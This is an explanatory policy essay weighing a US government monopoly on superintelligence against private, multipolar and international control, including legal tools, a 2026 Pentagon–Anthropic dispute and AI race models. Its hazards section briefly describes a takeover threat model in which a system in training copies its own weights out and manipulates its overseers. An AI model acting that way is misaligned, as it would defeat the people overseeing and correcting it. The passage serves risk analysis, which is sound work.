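# Would a US government monopoly on superintelligence be safer than private or multipolar control?

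## What are the choices for who controls superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it, but the closest systems belong to frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that these firms would not build superintelligence on their own. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would end up in charge and called this the only sane option. Five months later, a similar idea was the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in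 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security.

Most writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across cognitive tasks, to come before superintelligence. AGI matters here mainly because it could do AI research. A developer could run millions of copies of it as researchers, which is why Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence "shortly thereafter". Debates over an "AGI project" are usually about who will control superintelligence soon afterwards. Definitions of AGI vary. The Commission defines it as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence, while *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.

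Two more terms are important in the debate. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips, without repeating the training. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who copies weights leaves the owner with everything except sole possession. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If superintelligence confers one, who gets it first would determine nearly everything else. If it does not, several holders might coexist, as the nuclear powers do.

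The question has become urgent because AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

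### Five arrangements

Under a US government monopoly, the government alone owns or directs the development and use of the most capable AI and prevents others from building it. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a single project under direct government control, without arguing for or against it, and places it at the extreme end of a spectrum of state involvement. Existing procurement law might let the government take up the computing power that anyone else would need, without buying the companies.

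Control by competing private companies is closest to how AI development has worked so far. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that it took place mainly in the private sector, with very little government oversight. The government can still tax, inspect and sue the companies, so this arrangement can range from near-complete freedom to heavy regulation. Adam Thierer argues for the freer end of that range in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

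A few rival states might instead each hold their own superintelligence, most likely the United States and China at first. Writers call this a multipolar world, one where several independent actors hold comparable AI. The term also covers competing companies, but a government can step in when companies in its territory endanger the public, while nobody has that authority over two nuclear-armed states.

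Wide proliferation would put superintelligence in the hands of many governments, firms and small groups. It could happen through theft, sale, or the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Aschenbrenner doubts that open-source programmers will ever build superintelligence, because the computing clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and companies now keep their key methods secret. On this view, two or three developers will lead, and open models will trail them by a couple of years. Theft could nearly eliminate that gap.

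In a joint international project, several countries would build the system and share control of it. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and agreed not to use the weapons against others without mutual consent. A project that included China would be a much larger undertaking than a pact between close allies. Countries can also agree on international rules and leave companies to build the system. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would commit them to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but would not create a shared laboratory.

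Some people reject all five choices. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. A ban would also need an enforcer, so it would still matter which governments hold power over AI even if nobody built superintelligence.

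### Three claims in one

Anyone who favours a US government monopoly on superintelligence is making three claims: that one project is safer than several, that control by a state is safer than control by private firms, and that control by one country is safer than control by many. A person can believe any one of these and deny the other two.

One choice is whether to centralise development, which means merging several projects into one, whoever owns the result. The research organisation Forethought treats this separately from ownership in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind merged into a single private company, the West would have one project without state ownership. A joint international laboratory would also be one project, and no single country would own it.

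State ownership does not require merging companies. A government could nationalise three companies and leave them competing, or place officials in charge of each. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with "oligarchs". This objection is to the owners, so it applies equally whether the state then runs one laboratory or five. It also favours no particular state, since someone in France could make the same argument about French companies.

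The United States could try to stay ahead of other countries while its own firms keep competing, for instance by denying foreign developers the best chips. The Commission's proposal is closer to this than its "Manhattan Project" label suggests. Its stated goal is American leadership in AGI, and its main instrument is long government contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". The Commission did not ask Congress to merge those companies or to forbid private development. Aschenbrenner goes further, expecting the leading laboratories to merge in a government-led project, but he wants a coalition of democracies to take part. So neither founding text calls for an American monopoly in the strictest sense.

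If companies cannot keep out foreign spies, that would support government-run security, but it would not by itself justify having only one project. Forethought points out that the government could provide or require strong security at several projects.

### What "safer" means

Most fears about superintelligence concern four hazards, and an arrangement for controlling it is safer to the extent that it makes them less likely or less severe.

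Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can correct them any longer. It could begin before a product reaches the public. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that, while still in training, copies its own weights to outside computers, manipulates its overseers, or accelerates AI research beyond what people can follow. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting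 harder to measure. Even a well-meaning owner could lose control of a system without knowing how to build a controllable one.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of actors who control superintelligence. One group among thousands might use it to design a biological weapon or disable a power grid. The severity of this risk depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether AI makes attack or protection easier and cheaper. Wide access could even help if protection is easier, but if attack is much easier, one reckless holder is enough to cause serious harm.

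A war between great powers could start if one state believes its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and strikes while it still can. It could also start if the leading state is tempted to use its advantage before it fades. Hastings-Woodhouse counts such disturbances to the balance of power, and the military escalation they could cause, among the main risks of very powerful AI.

Illegitimate seizure of power includes what some writers call an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to take power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and technicians, any of whom might refuse to help. Aschenbrenner observes that the head of an AI company could manage without employees' cooperation once AI had taken over most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a president or a general. A foreign dictatorship that used superintelligence to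 impose its rule on other countries would also be seizing power illegitimately.

Racing between developers and theft of weights are better understood as causes of other hazards than as separate hazards. A developer in a race has less time for safety research, security and internal checks, so Forethought argues that racing raises the danger of AI takeover, proliferation and coups. Theft gives more actors access to the technology and shortens the leader's lead, which intensifies the race.

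An arrangement can reduce one hazard while making another worse, so whether it is safer overall depends on how much each hazard matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people agree that moving from competing companies to a single government project would cut the chance of catastrophic misuse from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 per cent to 6 per cent, and change nothing else. If one of them thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, the total falls from 13 to 10 and the government project is safer. If the other thinks a permanent dictatorship is three times as bad, the weighted total rises from 19 to 22 and the project is more dangerous. The answer changes at the point where dictatorship counts as exactly twice as bad. Arguing about espionage or export controls would not settle their disagreement, because they agree on the probabilities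 and differ on how bad each outcome is.

Forethought asks whether one should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. It tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, and it stresses how uncertain this is. Aschenbrenner puts the contest with authoritarian states first. According to the chapter summaries reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), the race puts "the free world's very survival" at stake. The two sides disagree about some facts, such as how China would respond, but a reader who accepted every factual claim they share would still have to decide whether to fear an American dictatorship or an authoritarian victory more.

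Whether a US monopoly would be safer also depends on whose safety is being considered. An American who trusts the US government may see a monopoly as protection from foreign attack, but it would leave Indians and Brazilians dependent on a government they cannot vote for.

### The national-security case for a state project

The idea of a government project for superintelligence circulated in Silicon Valley for years before 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the firm Gladstone AI, credits Aschenbrenner's essays with bringing the idea to a wide audience and cites the Commission's recommendation as a formal call for such a project. The current public argument for one comes from those essays and that recommendation.

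1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months could settle a war, and that by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete. The Commission makes a more general version of the claim in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its report: whichever country gains a lead in key technologies, above all those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour.

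2. China is a serious competitor. The Commission described the two countries in 2024 as "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies taken together, with the United States ahead in AI models and in advanced chips. China, in its account, was investing heavily to close the gap and was developing AI for military as well as economic ends. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", as Martina and Tong (2024) reported.

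3. Private companies cannot protect the weights from a determined foreign state. Aschenbrenner thinks that adequate security would require extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work in sealed government facilities and physical defence of the data centres, and that only the government can supply all of this. If the weights leak, the American lead disappears. The companies' own safety precautions then lose their value too, because the thief decides how carefully to run the copy. For Aschenbrenner this premise comes close to being sufficient on its own.

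4. Commercial rivals will not slow down when safety requires it. A developer with a lead could spend part of it on making the next system safe, but competing firms would have to agree to do so together. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with a period in which the situation changes every week. Someone might have to decide, on ambiguous test results, whether to delay a training run by three months just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the previous model.

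5. A weapon of this power needs a lawful chain of command, which elected governments have and chief executives do not.

6. Somebody will have to stabilise the world afterwards. Aschenbrenner lists defences for critical infrastructure against AI-driven hacking, countermeasures to new biological weapons, means of shutting down rogue AI systems, and a nonproliferation regime that keeps superintelligent weapons from hostile states and terrorists. The essay assigns all these tasks to the United States and its allies.

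The conclusion drawn from these premises is that the US government should lead a single national project, with allies alongside it and private firms working inside it. The premises about military power and China concern which country should be ahead. Those about espionage, command and the period afterwards concern the state's role. Only the premise about commercial rivalry bears directly on how many projects there should be.

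The two texts propose different government actions. All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report, in which they ask Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Apart from the multiyear contracts, the only specific measure they propose is a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top priority rating in US defence procurement, and suppliers must fill DX orders before others. Martina and Tong noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. The Commission did not specify who would command a finished system.

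In the project Aschenbrenner describes, researchers need not become government employees. The government's relationship with the AI laboratories might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the project might be a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for the computing clusters, and the Senate might confirm the senior officials, a safeguard that the Manhattan Project lacked. The alliance would offer other countries a deal modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they gave up their own projects, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence against them offensively. Once the most dangerous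 years had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive: a government project of this kind will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone thinks it wise. He compares it to the atomic bomb project. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for early research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be late and clumsy again, then to move all at once. The open questions are how early the government will act, which allies it will bring in and whether it will be competent. He says he has no confidence that it will be, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function.

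## How much control does the US government already have over frontier AI?

In December 2026 private companies still own the leading American models, and no federal law requires them to get a licence before training or releasing one. The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027 or 2028 does not yet exist. During the year, though, the government blacklisted one of the leading developers under laws written to protect government supply chains from threats such as sabotage. It also used export controls to force the same developer to withdraw its two most advanced models, and persuaded another developer to delay a launch simply by asking.

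### The legal tools

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government power to command AI companies. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the Truman administration could direct industry during the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for products as varied as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act's main section contains two powers. The first is to issue priority orders, which require a supplier to serve the government before other customers. Agencies issue these routinely, including for software. The second, to compel contracts and allocate services, goes much further. Under it, the president can force a firm to accept work and can distribute its services on whatever conditions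 he thinks national defence requires, though courts have barely tested that language.

How far the statute reaches depends on whether officials want an existing product or a new one. If they demand a model without the developer's usual contractual limits on customers, they can argue that this is the same product on different terms, and the developer can answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive but that the statute's breadth arguably favours the government. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. It looks like a demand for something the company does not make, and it might violate the First Amendment if courts treat training decisions as expression. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, adds that officials do not need to win such a case if threatening an order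 is enough to change a company's behaviour.

The government can also use the Act to compel companies to provide information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on training runs and safety tests, in an order that President Trump later rescinded. Congress must regularly renew these powers and does not always do so in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended most of them only to 30 September 2026, and a House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* proposed five more years.

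Export controls restrict which technology may leave the country or reach foreign nationals. In AI, the government had used them mainly to keep advanced chips from China, but the same rules can apply to a model that a company offers online. A service open to anyone cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, so a ban on foreign use may force the company to shut out Americans too. The controls work less well on open-weight models because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government can therefore act only at certain chokepoints.

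The government has influence over AI companies as a customer. It can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, and it can sometimes tell its other contractors to avoid that company too. Being cut off from those contractors may hurt the company more than losing the sale, because many large technology firms, including those that host AI models, also work for the military.

Classification lets the government control who sees its secrets. Companies that want intelligence or weapons work need a security clearance, which the government can grant or refuse. It can also classify its own tests of a model to keep the results from the public. Its power over a company's private research is much weaker, because the president's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes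 them secret from the moment anyone creates them, even in a private laboratory. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, and an order forbidding researchers to publish would face the First Amendment's strong presumption against censorship in advance.

A shareholding would give the government a claim on profits and perhaps some votes. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in early June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). A stake of that size would not by itself give the government control of the company. It could even weaken government oversight, since Kalash warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or challenge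 anti-competitive conduct.

### Limits on outright seizure

None of these tools lets the president take a company from its owners. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An old provision of the draft law still allows the president to take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", and a court might well decide that an AI model is neither.

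Without a statute, a president would have to claim the power under the Constitution, and the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do this. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it.

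Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who seized an AI company by decree would probably be on weak ground, because a court could read the expiry of the requisition power in 1953 as a refusal by Congress. But *Youngstown* restrains only a president who acts without Congress's authorisation. Congress could authorise a takeover, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

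Even if a law authorized a takeover, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Google and Microsoft are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, so it would be hard to define what the government was buying. Paying the companies also wouldn't oblige their researchers to stay.

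The amendment makes seizure expensive, but it does much less to restrain regulation. When a rule reduces the value of property without transferring it, courts usually weigh the size of the loss, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose these cases. A government that wants to control AI companies as cheaply as possible therefore has good reason to regulate them instead of taking their shares.

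### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's restrictions on military users included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. The Pentagon at first accepted these restrictions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

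Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. The practical stakes were smaller than they appeared, because Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

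On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems, and cut it off from federal work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Rozenshtein observed that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

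Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and made a formal risk determination on 3 March. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Pentagon still needed Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

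Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. It was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which would be surprising if it really feared sabotage.

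The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the government.

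The judges disagreed over how to read the 2018 Act, which defines a supply-chain risk through acts such as sabotage, extracting data and manipulating a system. Anthropic argued that these acts imply bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, explains that the majority disagreed because to "manipulate" a system can simply mean to control it. On that reading, a supplier who openly restricts what its product may do can count as a risk whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. She warned that under the majority's rule, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable becomes a risk.

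Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 Act therefore still stands. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which remained open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon will be able to punish a supplier for terms in an ordinary licence, which gives it strong influence over the terms AI companies are willing to offer. However, Anthropic never withdrew the two restrictions that the Pentagon originally wanted removed.

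### From voluntary testing to a forced withdrawal

Mythos led other parts of the government to get involved. Anthropic judged the model so good at finding software flaws that it gave access only to selected firms and organisations when it announced Mythos in April 2026. The White House drafted an executive order on early government access to such models, but cancelled the signing ceremony in May, a few hours before it was due to start. Lawfare reported that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had prompted the cancellation. Opponents feared that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

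President Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing, according to Just Security. Developers could now choose to discuss a model with the government, give it access 30 days before public release, and let selected operators of critical infrastructure use the model early, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* sets out. The administration had little legal authority to go further. Another Just Security article noted that a compulsory permit would have needed either a new statute or an existing one, which the order did not invoke.

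Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. Officials believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem limited and said that officials had given it no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly raised the alarm. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

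OpenAI was affected next. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

In early August the administration finished the detailed framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Techdirt, citing Axios, wrote that officials would use classified tests to vet models' hacking abilities, then share the models with federal agencies and trusted companies. Open-weight models would reportedly be exempt. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many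 Open Questions* (Conner 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument he had already made for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached the same view independently. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary approval regime and took the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The public evidence for such a system is thin, consisting of one compulsory withdrawal and one launch delayed by request. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product for 19 days has reason to treat the next request as an order. The Center for American Progress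 accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political favour.

The government also relied on persuasion. On 29 September, AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Officials can quote such a promise against a company, but they cannot enforce it in court.

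In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, the country's main codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they replied in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse, but they announced no pause. Classification rules give the agency no obvious power over mathematics done in a private company, so it had good reason to make a request rather than issue an order.

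### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means growing state control over privately owned AI companies through contracts, export controls, testing and access rules. Since 2024 some analysts have argued that this is how the government will take charge of AI, and that a new Manhattan Project is unlikely. In their view, officials mostly want to know about dangerous capabilities early, secure the best models for the military, and keep them from rivals. The government could meet each of these aims with a narrower measure, such as placing inspectors in a laboratory, requiring approval for large training runs, limiting who may buy a model, or demanding a seat on the board. Ownership would cost far more and might drive away the investors and researchers on whom the American lead depends. These analysts therefore expect officials to respond to each new threat by adding another measure, and to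 turn to a full takeover only when everything else has failed.

The Cairo Review divides this escalation into three stages. The first is visibility, which the government gains through reporting rules, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the government controls some releases and who may use the riskiest abilities. The third is operational integration, in which companies run classified development work, depend on defence contracts, and set aside computing capacity at the government's direction. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs.

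By the summer of 2026 the United States had clearly reached the stage of conditional permission, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, and had begun integration. The military already had its own versions of Claude, and the press reported in June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Four events could push Washington further, in the Cairo Review's analysis:

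- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, for instance in hacking, biology or autonomous research.
- Regulators learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
- A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, threatens the American advantage.

Mythos was an early case of a model crossing such a threshold. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the military already depends on it to some degree.

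Government control has also receded at times. The Biden reporting rules disappeared, the Defense Production Act lapsed for a time, Fable 5 came back, and a federal judge struck down much of the campaign against Anthropic. The thesis is also hard to refute, because almost any new rule can count as a step towards nationalisation. Banks and airlines are inspected and licensed, but few people would call them nationalised. A more informative question is who makes the final decision about training, releasing and using a model. In 2026 the government gained a good deal of influence over release, fought inconclusively over use, and left training almost entirely to the companies.

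### What the government still lacks

For superintelligence, the most serious gap in the government's control is training. Early access under the June order begins at most 30 days before a public launch, and only for companies that volunteer. A developer can finish a model months earlier and use it for AI research inside the company, and no federal official has clear legal power to stop this. If the decisive advance comes from systems that a company never sells, control over releases won't cover it.

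The US government cannot tell companies such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind what to research or build next, and its right to make them retrain existing models is disputed.

The US government also has no general power to prevent others from building advanced AI, which a monopoly would require. Chip controls slow foreign developers but don't stop them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models domestically. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that courts have not settled whether publishing weights is protected speech.

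The government has no settled procedure even for releases, where its influence is greatest. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision in the Fable 5 episode. Congress has not yet said which of them should make the final decision.

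## Would a single project feel less pressure to cut corners on safety?

The US government leaves training almost entirely to the companies, so each developer decides how much time and computing power to spend on making a new model safe. One argument for a single project is that commercial rivals will not slow down when safety requires it, so merging them should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But a US monopoly would merge only the American developers, and those in China would keep building their own models.

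### Why competitors skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument as a game. In the simplest case, two teams compete, and each knows how capable the other is. Each team chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

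Each team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values the other team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, it thinks a safe win for the other team is as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose the leader is more capable than the follower by an amount D and chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, which gives it 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, for an average of s(1 − e). Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − D, which makes up for its lower capability and wins the race, for an average of about s − D. Overtaking is better for the follower if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore loses if it chooses safety above D/e. It wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e. If D is larger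 than e, D/e is above 1, and the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by D = 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The American company chooses s = 0.2, so the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If it chose s = 0.5 instead, the Chinese company could win with safety just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.25 from standing aside. Now suppose the United States pools its computing power in one project and doubles the lead to 0.2. Safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. However, governments may see the contest as a matter of national survival, while companies see it as competition for a market. If the state project also doubles enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.2 and the risk returns to 80 per cent.

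The case for merging is stronger if the nearest competitor is also American. If a second American company trails the first by only 0.05, again with enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of just 0.1, and the risk is 90 per cent. A merger would remove this close competitor, and the leader's safety level would then depend on its larger lead over the Chinese team.

Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same level of enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in their derivation. An American project that felt no hostility towards China would still have to hurry if China dreaded an American victory. Promises about how the winner will behave, such as the one Aschenbrenner wants the allies to make, would therefore improve safety if the other side believed them.

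The paper also covers larger races in which chance decides how capable each team is. With enmity at its maximum and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formulas give a 67 per cent risk for two teams and 83 per cent for five. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the figures fall to 50 and 80 per cent, since a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners on safety. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

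These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The lead and the level of enmity are inputs, so the model cannot show whether a state project would double either one. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, without negotiating, watching what the other does or sharing safety research, and no regulator can bind them both. Each team is also a single decision-maker, which leaves out pressure from inside a project, such as from a president who wants results before an election.

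### How much difference does the number of developers make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would ruin its competitors too. In the main scenario, with three laboratories, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The chance is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five. If a common rule set every laboratory's pace in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

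Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still cuts it, to about 4 per cent.

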